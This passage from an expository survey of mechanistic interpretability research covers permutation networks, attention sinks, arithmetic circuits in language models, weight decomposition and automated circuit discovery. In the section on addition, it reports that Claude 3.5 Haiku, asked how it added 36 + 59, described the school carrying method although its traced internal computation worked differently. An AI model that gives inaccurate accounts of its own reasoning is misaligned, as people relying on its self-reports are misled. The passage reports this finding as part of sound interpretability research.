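The numbers cancel only when the two places agree. If the neuron is active, the card certainly does not end in place 5. A neuron with the usual ReLU function outputs zero for negative sums as well as for zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover the negative sums. Neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final place are enough to identify every permutation. The sets of permutations that send a given card to a given place are examples of cosets, and the networks also used some less intuitive cosets.

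Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Accuracy fell to 0% when they flipped the sign of one input's contribution, so that matching places no longer cancelled, but stayed at 100% when they flipped both signs. Their account also implies that an absolute value would work better than a ReLU, because one neuron could then detect both positive and negative mismatches. Making this replacement in trained networks lowered the loss, which the matrix account does not predict.

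They also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' evidence had looked so good. They proved that counting the cosets shared by the true answer and a candidate gives scores that correlate with the traces, so the logits could match the matrix account even if the network multiplied no matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later found structure that both groups had missed. The weights contain a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced ones in four dimensions, and the matrices from Chughtai and colleagues' account rearrange these vectors among themselves. This connects the matrices to the cosets, because one can describe a rearrangement either by the matrix that performs it or by where each vector goes.

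Wu and colleagues turned their explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network faster than trying every input. For 45% of the networks, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. Even the combined explanation leaves many networks without a strong guarantee, although the task has only 14,400 possible inputs.

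### Attention patterns that mislead

People who look for an algorithm in a transformer often start with attention patterns. The obvious algorithm for processing nested brackets of several types keeps a stack of the brackets that are still open, and a head that attends to the most recent unclosed bracket would be the obvious sign of it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines which two-layer transformers can solve this task when nesting depth is limited.

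Solutions to the bracket-matching task provably share a balance condition. Roughly, inserting or deleting a matched pair of brackets must not affect later predictions. Very different attention patterns can satisfy this condition, and a single layer's pattern can be nearly random while the network as a whole still works. Ordinary training also produced a wide variety of patterns, most of which did not look like a stack.

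They conclude that examining a single head or weight matrix in isolation can suggest the wrong algorithm. Liu and colleagues' bracket-matching networks with random, frozen attention weights support this conclusion. All the solutions do satisfy the balance condition, but it is a property of the network as a whole.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

If looking at one part is unreliable, a researcher can test complete explanations instead. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation passes such tests. They trained networks without attention on logical functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

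Researchers usually look for a network's algorithm in one of two ways. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret its parts. In one study of a network that computes XOR, dozens of circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly, and a typical circuit had hundreds of consistent interpretations as logic gates. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that behave like its variables when researchers intervene on them. Several algorithms passed this test for the same network, and one algorithm could match several different sets of activations.

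XOR has only four possible inputs, so matching its behaviour rules out few explanations. A language model has to be right on vastly more inputs, which rules out many explanations, but it also has vastly more parts from which to build new ones. Nobody can count the possible explanations for a large model, so we don't know which effect is larger. The XOR case does show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being the only one that does. Researchers need another reason to prefer one explanation, such as simplicity or success in predicting new experiments.

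### What separately trained models share

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, responds to this problem by looking for what all the solutions have in common. Schiffman defines an algorithmic core as a small subspace of a model's activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task. The method selects directions in which the activations vary a lot and which strongly affect the output. It then checks that the model still performs the task when only those directions remain, and that performance drops to near chance when they are removed.

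Three one-layer transformers, trained from different random starting weights on sequences from a four-state Markov chain, ended up with almost completely different weights. Each had a three-dimensional core inside its 64-dimensional hidden state. The three cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but their contents correlated at about 0.99 after a suitable linear transformation. Inside each core, the state also changed from one token to the next at the same characteristic rates as the true Markov chain.

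Much of this agreement may follow from the task, whatever the algorithm, because any model that predicts the chain well has to produce the right four probabilities. They sum to one, so three of them determine the fourth.

The results on modular addition are more informative because several solutions were available. All three networks learned rotations, but they used different sets. Training them for longer did not make them converge on the simplest solution. Under weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks approached the full set of 26 possible rotations for addition modulo 53. Schiffman's explanation is that using many small rotations takes less total weight than using a few large ones. Chughtai and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about permutations, where their networks used solutions from a common family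 but differed in which ones they used.

Schiffman also extracted cores from six language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each, one direction controls whether the model prefers a singular or a plural verb, and flipping it reverses the preference. For the name-copying task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, each model has cores at two sites, and a linear map between them works across model families.

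So some regularities don't depend on a single training run. But a core identifies the information a model uses at some point in its computation, and two models could compute that information in different ways. Cores are therefore compatible with the many circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted, and don't show which one a model has.

### How large language models add

Researchers have proposed at least three explanations of how language models do simple arithmetic. Unlike the small networks above, these models learned arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text.

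In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models use a "bag of heuristics" to do arithmetic. They gave four models, including Llama3-8B, prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find which parts of each model affect the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers from about the middle of the model onwards then produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, measured on prompts that the model answers correctly.

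Within those MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many follow a recognisable rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others depend on the last digit of the result or on only one of the inputs. For each operator, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one such rule. The match was loose, because a neuron counted if its most activating prompts overlapped enough with those the rule predicts. They conclude that the model adds up many weak hints rather than running a general algorithm or memorising the answers.

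Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something that looks much more like an algorithm. In three models of similar size, they could describe the representation of a number as a helix, which combines the number's magnitude with its position on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that the models add two numbers by rotating these helices, as in the clock algorithm.

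The third account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how it adds 36 + 59. They used attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, and another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

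These accounts may describe the same things in different words. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 5 is a heuristic in the first account, part of a circle of period 10 in the second, and part of the last-digit path in the third. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) confirms part of this overlap. It finds neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the ones and tens digits of a sum, like the features reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already found such neurons.

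*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test so far, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" To answer, Llama-3.1-8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. Although the model represents months on a circle, it does not find the answer by moving six steps around it.

The researchers showed this by patching. When they took the activations for the sum from "6 + 8 =" and inserted them into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. The error makes sense if the model stores the number mainly as positions on circles, because 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle whose period divides 100.

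They traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. Within a group, the outputs add up to an arrow that points at the answer.

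For 18 + 4, the groups with periods 10 and 20 both point to 2, while the longer periods help separate 22 from 2 and 42. Two of the neurons deal only with whether the answer is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers such as 21 and 23. On its own, each of these two neurons looks like a simple heuristic.

This suggests that the first two accounts describe one mechanism at different levels, at least for addition in this layer. Nikankin and colleagues were right that no single neuron computes the sum and that many partial clues combine to produce it. But "bag" is misleading for these 28 neurons, because their periods fit together and the model uses the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also consistent with this, because periods of 2 and 5 are enough to determine the last digit and the longer periods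 give the approximate size. Nobody has tested that correspondence in Claude itself.

Some of the disagreement remains. The 28 neurons are in one layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues' rules cover about 3,200 neurons in 16 layers. Those rules also apply to multiplication and division, where rotating by an angle is no longer the obvious method. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator are specific to it. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into "February", and many of the model's mistakes seem to arise there. Patching showed that the model had computed the right sum in 63% of a sample of months questions that it got wrong.

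They also don't claim that other models add in the same way, and some may not. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that what they learn depends on how numbers are split into tokens. If a number takes several tokens, the model has to compute each part of the answer modulo 1,000, and it learns to represent numbers on circles. If a number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation the model learns depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training.

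## Why a single attention head is often the wrong unit

Training does not require a rule to occupy exactly one attention head. Researchers have still mostly described attention circuits as lists of whole heads, such as the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, because the architecture already separates the heads. Neurons pose a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where no single neuron adds two numbers and Feucht and colleagues could describe the addition only by treating 28 neurons as a group.

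### Attention maps as explanations

An attention map plots how much each token attends to each of the others, but the words with the most attention do not necessarily matter most to the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that early studies of transformers encouraged people to treat the map as an explanation of the output. Those studies found heads that link verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", or pronouns to the people they refer to.

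Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the idea that attention weights explain a model's predictions. They mostly studied BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, with an attention layer on top. In one example, the network rated a film review as negative and attended strongly to "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". They kept the rest of the network fixed and found very different attention weights that emphasized "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

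"Attention is not Explanation" compared each word's attention weight with its effect on the output, as measured by gradients. In BiLSTMs, the average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset (1 would be perfect agreement). In simpler networks that process each word separately before the attention layer, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. This difference suggests that the correlations in BiLSTMs are weak partly because the vector at each word already contains information about nearby words. A network that attends to "was" may therefore be using information from a nearby word such as "waste". The same can happen in a transformer, where the residual stream at each position contains information from other positions after the first attention layer.

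Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They trained networks end to end to produce misleading attention weights. Even when the training succeeded, the weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test. So the existence of alternative weights does not show that the learned ones are uninformative. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are a good source of hypotheses, which researchers have to test by intervening on the model.

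### Attention sinks

A large attention weight can also mean that a head is doing almost nothing, since its weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant. In language models, much of this spare attention usually goes to the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many positions.

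If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the weight on the sink acts as a volume control for the rest of the head, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains. Write $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ for the attention weights on all the other tokens, rescaled to add up to one. The head's output is then

$$h_i \approx (1 - A_{i1}) \sum_{j=2}^{i} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

A head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token adds the same vector to the residual stream as it would without that attention sink, but at a tenth of the strength. The attention map shows a bright stripe at the first token, while the head's rule is in the faint remaining 10%.

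The causal mask helps explain why the first token becomes the sink. That token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while later tokens get averages, which tend to vary less. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a sink. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but making its vector longer did not.

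Some sinks do carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained small attention models on two artificial tasks that produce similar attention maps for different reasons. In the first, a head had to output nothing for tokens with a certain property and reproduce all the others. It learned a sink with a value vector close to zero. In the second, a two-layer model had to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. That token became the sink, and its value vector was as long as those of other tokens.

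Fesser and colleagues call the first kind a no-op sink and the second a broadcast sink. They prove that a head can use a strong sink to stay silent only if the sink's value vector $v_s$ is short. If at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the attention goes to the sink, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

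If 95% of the attention is on the sink, $\delta = 0.01$ and $V = 1$, the sink's value vector has a length of at most about 0.06. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector, up to a scale factor, at every position.

These two measurements separated the sinks in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer whose tokens are image patches. Many sinks in its early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while a group in deeper layers matched the description of broadcast sinks. In experiments on pretrained vision transformers, setting a no-op sink's value to zero made little difference to the final representations, but removing a broadcast sink's contribution changed them.

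Language models may differ from the vision transformers, partly because the causal mask prevents the first token from collecting information from the rest of the text. The first token could still broadcast a constant, though. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies language models that also process audio and video, and describes the sinks' contribution as a bias shared by all tokens. Even a no-op sink, which adds nothing, can be necessary. Blocking attention to one in the vision transformers was disruptive because the attention then had to go to tokens with ordinary values. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the start marker can substantially damage a language model that learned to rely on it.

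### Two mismatches between heads and rules

A head with a no-op sink may be silent for one token and active for the next, and when it is active it need not always follow the same rule. This becomes clear when we write the QK circuit as a sum of simple terms:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k a_k b_k^\top$$

Each term adds $(a_k \cdot x_i)(b_k \cdot x_j)$ to the score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$. If $a_k$ is the direction for "this is a verb" and $b_k$ the direction for "this is a pronoun", the term makes verbs attend to pronouns. Another term in the same head could make closing brackets attend to opening ones. A head with 128-dimensional keys can have up to 128 independent terms. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) cites work by Ahmad and colleagues in which a single head carried out several independent computations,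 which the researchers could switch on or off separately by intervening on individual directions.

Rules in the same head still interfere with one another because they compete for attention in one softmax and share one OV circuit. This is why the head that promotes "keep in mind" also mistakenly promotes "keep in bay".

The opposite mismatch occurs when several heads carry out one rule together. This can be useful because each head copies only a limited amount of information. In a model with 128-dimensional heads, a single head can read at most 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions. If later layers use more information than that about the previous token, several heads have to attend to it, each copying something different.

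Spreading one rule across several heads is often called attention-head superposition, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reserves that term for a layer that runs more rules than the number of heads it spreads them over. If three heads all attend to the previous token and do nothing else, the rule is spread out but not in superposition by this definition, and an analyst can recover it by studying the three heads together.

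Now suppose a layer has three rules but only two heads, A and B. Head A implements the first and third rules, and head B implements the second and third. A later layer can distinguish the rules by whether A, B or both copied a token. This works as long as only one rule applies at a time. If the first and second rules select the same token, the result is indistinguishable from the third rule. Grouping the heads doesn't help an analyst, because no group implements only the third rule. The layer stores rules much as the residual stream stores features under the superposition hypothesis. Bushnaq and colleagues think layers may not generally store rules this way.

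The terms in the sum above are an obvious alternative to heads, but there are infinitely many ways to write the same matrix as such a sum, and most have no useful interpretation. Methods for splitting heads differ mainly in how they choose among these sums.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues choose by asking which parts of the weights a model needs on each input. They trained a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer, then decomposed all of its weight matrices except the embedding and unembedding. The method writes each matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-one pieces:

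$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece measures how much of the direction $V_c$ is in the matrix's input and adds that much of the direction $U_c$ to the matrix's output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, and the pieces need not be perpendicular, so they can describe features in superposition. A small leftover matrix accounts for any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

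A second network, trained along with the pieces, estimates how necessary each piece is at each position in a text. Its estimate $g_c$ runs from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (indispensable). The researchers then replace the matrix with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and require the model's output to stay nearly the same for every permitted choice of the multipliers $m_c$. An indispensable piece must stay at full strength, while an unnecessary one can be at any strength from zero to full. Nobody can test every combination, so training uses random combinations and ones that a search selects for being especially damaging.

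The output must stay the same when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is removed, not only when all of them are removed at once. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. The method therefore has to count both as necessary. Without this rule, the method could also create a separate piece for every training text, tuned to reproduce the right output for that text alone, which would make the decomposition a lookup table. The rule prevents this because the pieces made for other texts can be switched on at any time and would ruin the output.

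Two penalties keep the explanation short. The first discourages using many pieces on each token. The second is larger for one piece that is needed half of the time than for two pieces that are each needed a quarter of the time, which encourages the method to separate unrelated jobs. About 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and the average token needed 205 of them.

Once the query and key matrices are in pieces, the attention score in head $h$ becomes a sum over pairs of one query piece $c$ and one key piece $c'$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$,

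$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\; \big(U_{Q,c}^{h\,\top} R_{j-i}\, U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\; (V_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The first factor is how strongly the current token activates the query piece, and the last is how strongly the earlier token activates the key piece. The middle factor is how well the two pieces match in a given head at the distance between the two tokens, where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation from rotary position encoding. Only the middle factor depends on the head. If it is large in several heads, the same pair of pieces raises the score in all of them.

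Suppose "is" activates a query piece with strength 2, an earlier "it" activates a key piece with strength 3, and the two pieces match with strength 1.5 in one head and 0 in another. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 to the first head's score for attending to "it" and nothing to the second's. If the earlier word is instead "she", which does not activate the key piece, the pair adds nothing in either head.

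### The previous-token rule

The model's second layer contains what looks like an ordinary previous-token head, the kind that gives an induction head information about each token's predecessor. It attends to the previous token more than any other head in the layer does, but only about 60% of its attention goes there on average. Other heads in the layer also attend substantially to the previous token.

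Bushnaq and colleagues traced attention to recent tokens to one query piece and one key piece. Both are necessary on nearly every token (97% for the query piece and almost 100% for the key piece). They match strongly at short distances but weakly or negatively at longer ones, and this pattern appears in several heads. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all of those heads. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect.

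The same query piece also works with other key pieces, so this experiment does not isolate the pair. In a more specific test, the researchers subtracted only this pair's contribution from the scores, which also eliminated the attention to recent tokens on the prompts they examined. The name "previous token" is slightly too precise, since the pair raises attention to several recent tokens.

Two other rules in the same layer show how differently rules can be distributed:

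| Rule | Query piece responds to | Key piece responds to | Where the pair acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to recent tokens | almost every token | almost every token | most heads, at short distances |
| Attend to earlier boundaries in the text | almost every token (the same piece) | punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words | almost every head, at distances that vary by head |
| Link a verb such as "is" or "seems" to "it" | forms of "to be" and similar verbs | "it" | mainly one head, and weakly in another |

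The previous-token head takes part in both of the first two rules, and other heads share each of its roles. The third rule is closer to the traditional picture of one head with one job. But it is crude, and a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The query piece for these verbs also pairs with another key piece, which partly duplicates the rule and responds to "there" and "here" as well as "it".

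The heads that attend to recent tokens seem to copy different information about them. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that these heads' OV circuits read and found about as much overlap as between random matrices. This fits the idea that the model spreads the rule across heads because one head cannot copy enough information, though they describe the evidence as weak. The layer uses 15 query pieces for its six heads, so it may have more rules than heads. But a piece is not the same thing as a rule, and they do not claim to have found superposition in the strict sense.

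### What the decomposition costs and leaves out

The second network has eight layers and a stream 2,048 numbers wide, which works out at roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that several settings usually need extensive tuning for each new model.

The result is also only an approximation. The original model's average loss on new text was 2.71. With only the necessary pieces switched on, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for "necessary", a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. A long enough search can find combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal severely damages the output. This is a serious problem because the method requires that removing unnecessary pieces, in any combination,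 leaves the output largely intact.

The decomposition finds different pieces when it is repeated from different random starting points. When the researchers matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28. That is well above the 0.01 for pieces matched before training, but far below the 1 that identical pieces would score. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the query and key pieces behind the previous-token rule may not be the only correct description of it, although the drop in attention after removing the query piece would still be a real effect in the model.

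The attention analysis also covers only three behaviours in one layer. It explains more about where the heads attend than about why. The researchers can guess that information about the last bracket or line break helps the model close brackets and continue lists, but they did not trace how later layers use that information.

### Other ways to divide attention

Several cheaper methods divide up the attention of individual heads:

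| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Largest models tried | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | all of a model's weights and a large sample of text | rank-one pieces that can span heads | 67 million parameters | the output survives the removal of unnecessary pieces |
| Singular vectors | one head's QK product | perpendicular pairs of directions, in order of strength | GPT-2 and Pythia models | a few pairs account for an attention score |
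| Contrastive covariances | queries and keys from examples that differ in one chosen property | the part of the head's query and key space that represents the property | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B | interventions there move attention as predicted, and the property accounts for part of the score |
| Rule-based descriptions | features of a head's input and output | rules for when an output feature is active | GPT-2 small | the rules predict whether the feature is active |

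**Singular vectors.** Singular value decomposition is a standard way to write any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms. It requires the directions on each side to be perpendicular to one another and ranks the terms by size. For a QK circuit,

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

where $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ one on the key side and $\sigma_k$ the strength of the term. The calculation needs no training and no choice of examples. But a model has no obvious reason to store its features in perpendicular directions, so it is surprising that earlier studies found singular vectors that correspond to meaningful features.

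Franco and colleagues investigated why this happens with a toy model that has an attention head and must store 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained the head to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. The head's QK circuit ended up with a single large term, whose two directions closely matched those two features. The two features also became perpendicular to all the others during training, which reduces interference. With 20 pairs of features of differing importance, the match still held, and the most important pairs got the largest terms.

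Franco and colleagues also prove that when only one pair of features is relevant, the singular vectors match that pair exactly if the features as a whole are spread evenly over all directions. Otherwise, correlations between features tilt the singular vectors away from the pair. The features of real models aren't known in advance, so they instead tested the theory's prediction that only a few singular directions should contribute to any one attention score. They report that GPT-2 and Pythia models behave this way. This evidence is indirect, because a score can be the sum of a few terms without each term being a feature that the model uses.

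Each attention head has its own set of singular vectors, so these vectors cannot describe a rule that spans several heads. With rotary position encoding, a head has a different set for each distance between tokens.

**Contrastive covariances.** An analyst who already suspects that a head uses a certain property can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect many queries $q$ and pair each with two keys. One key, $k_+$, matches the query in the chosen property and the other, $k_-$, does not, while everything else about them stays the same. Suppose a head selects items from a list by category, and the prompt asks for fruit. The matching key could come from "apple" and the other from "hammer". The difference

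$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^\top]$$

cancels whatever the two cases have in common. Its singular vectors give the directions in which queries and keys represent the property, and the number of large singular values gives the number of dimensions it occupies.

In toy heads with two known properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as both properties fitted into the head. Lee and colleagues then swapped the parts of two tokens' keys that represent these properties. All the attention moved from the original token to the other, while swapping random directions had much less effect. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them together and the method could no longer separate them. This compression is superposition of features inside one head's query and key space, which is different from superposition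 of rules across heads.

Lee and colleagues used the method on heads in Llama and Qwen models that select items by category, and on features that record which things in a text belong together. Because the score is linear in the query, they can calculate how much each property contributes to it and how much remains unexplained. The unexplained part is important to check because the method finds only properties that someone thought to look for. Even in the toy heads, the analyst's units did not always match the model's, since some heads had split one designed property into several independent parts.

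**Rule-based descriptions.** The other methods produce directions, which someone still has to interpret. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) translate a head's behaviour into patterns of words. They start from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and use these directions as the features of the head's input and output. For an output feature $u$, every combination of a query feature $d_q$ and a key feature $d_k$ has two scores:

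$$\text{attention score} = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k, \qquad \text{value score} = u^\top W_V\, d_k$$

If the attention score and the value score are both high, the result is a skip-gram rule of the form "if $d_k$ occurs anywhere before $d_q$, activate $u$". For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" could promote "English". If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the result is an absence rule. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" would then suppress "English", even though Montreal is a Canadian city. When both kinds of rule apply to the same text, the outcome can depend on how often each key feature occurs, because the key features compete for the same attention.

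The usual way to interpret a feature is to read the texts that activate it most. This makes absence rules easy to miss, because those texts don't show what would have turned the feature off. Friedman and colleagues found absence rules for more than a quarter of the features they studied in GPT-2 small's first layer.

One test of skip-gram rules used 100 features from every head in the model. The rules had to distinguish texts that strongly activate a feature from texts that do not activate it at all. Some features needed only one rule, such as "If" followed later by "then". About 100 rules described most features well, but the rules did worse in later layers. A list of 100 rules is a long explanation for one output feature of one head, and the test left out the weak activations that would be hardest to predict. In later layers, the input features also need descriptions before anyone can read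 the rules as patterns of words.

Researchers can train a sparse replacement for an attention layer to imitate the original, using a record of the original layer's inputs and outputs. The replacement has many more heads, but each does something simple and only a few are active at a time, so it is easier to study. In principle, this could separate rules that the original layer spreads over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues write that satisfactory methods of this kind have been hard to find for attention, whereas similar replacements for MLP layers, called transcoders, are well established.

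Experiments that replaced all four MLP layers of a language model with transcoders show why a replacement's accuracy can be misleading. When each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training, the best set raised the loss by only 0.18. When each received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 3. Transcoders trained under the second condition did well there but failed under the first, so they had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLP layers. Keeping only the necessary pieces of the original weights raised the loss by 0.3 to 0.4 under either condition.

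## Finding the parts that matter by switching them off

Most studies of circuits in language models still treat whole heads, MLP layers or neurons as the units, because splitting the weights more finely takes so much compute. Finding out by experiment which units a behaviour depends on is called circuit discovery. Researchers choose a behaviour they can measure with a single number and write pairs of prompts that differ only in what the behaviour depends on. Then they ablate or patch parts of the model and keep the parts where doing so changes the number. They don't need to guess the algorithm in advance.

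### How Wang and colleagues found the name-copying circuit

The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They paired these prompts with others that filled the same 15 sentence templates with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar the same but left no repeated name and no right answer.

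Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything that comes later, so it mixes the head's direct effect on the answer with its influence on later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces the output only along chosen routes. They started with the direct route from each head to the logits, which led them to the three copying heads, or name movers. Next they patched the routes from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found four more heads. They continued backwards until they reached the heads that detect the repeated name.

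| Type of head | Number | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | the first "John" or the token after it | signal that John has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) | 4 | the second "John" | steer the name movers away from John |
| Name movers | 3 | "Mary" | raise the logit of the name they attend to |
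| Negative name movers | 2 | "Mary" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | varies from head to head | copy the right name if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads could send the name movers a signal to avoid either the name "John" or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that reversed only one of these signals. Both signals mattered, but position mattered more. Patching altered positions into the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names while keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

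The output of the induction heads in this circuit therefore serves as a pointer to an earlier position, rather than as the usual prediction of the next token. A standard induction score would identify these heads but would not reveal this use.

The circuit also leaves much of the computation unexplained. Wang and colleagues did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLP layers contribute. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later layers together left the model unable to do the task.

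### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this kind of search. ACDC treats the model as a graph in which an edge connects one part's output to a later part's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately.

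ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes. At each edge, it substitutes the value from the paired prompt and measures how much the model's output changes, usually by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

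Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC recovered most of a circuit that researchers had found by hand. It also produced an outline of a new circuit, for predicting gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small. But ACDC tests edges one at a time, so the result can depend on the order. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. The finished circuit doesn't show that the deleted head could also produce the answer.

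Other methods avoid testing every edge separately. Subnetwork probing trains a mask over the parts of the model, much like the gates that Huang and colleagues used to prune their decompiled programs. Gradient-based methods are faster still. If $m$ is the measured behaviour, $a$ an activation and $a'$ its value on the paired prompt, the effect of patching is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

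A single backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every activation at once. The estimate is only good if $m$ changes at a steady rate between $a$ and $a'$, and with attention it often doesn't. In the induction example with four tokens, a score of 10 put 99.99% of the weight on the right token. Lowering the score to 0 would reduce this to 25%, but the gradient gives an estimated drop of only about 0.1 percentage points, because the softmax is almost flat at a score of 10. The method could therefore miss the head's most important input.

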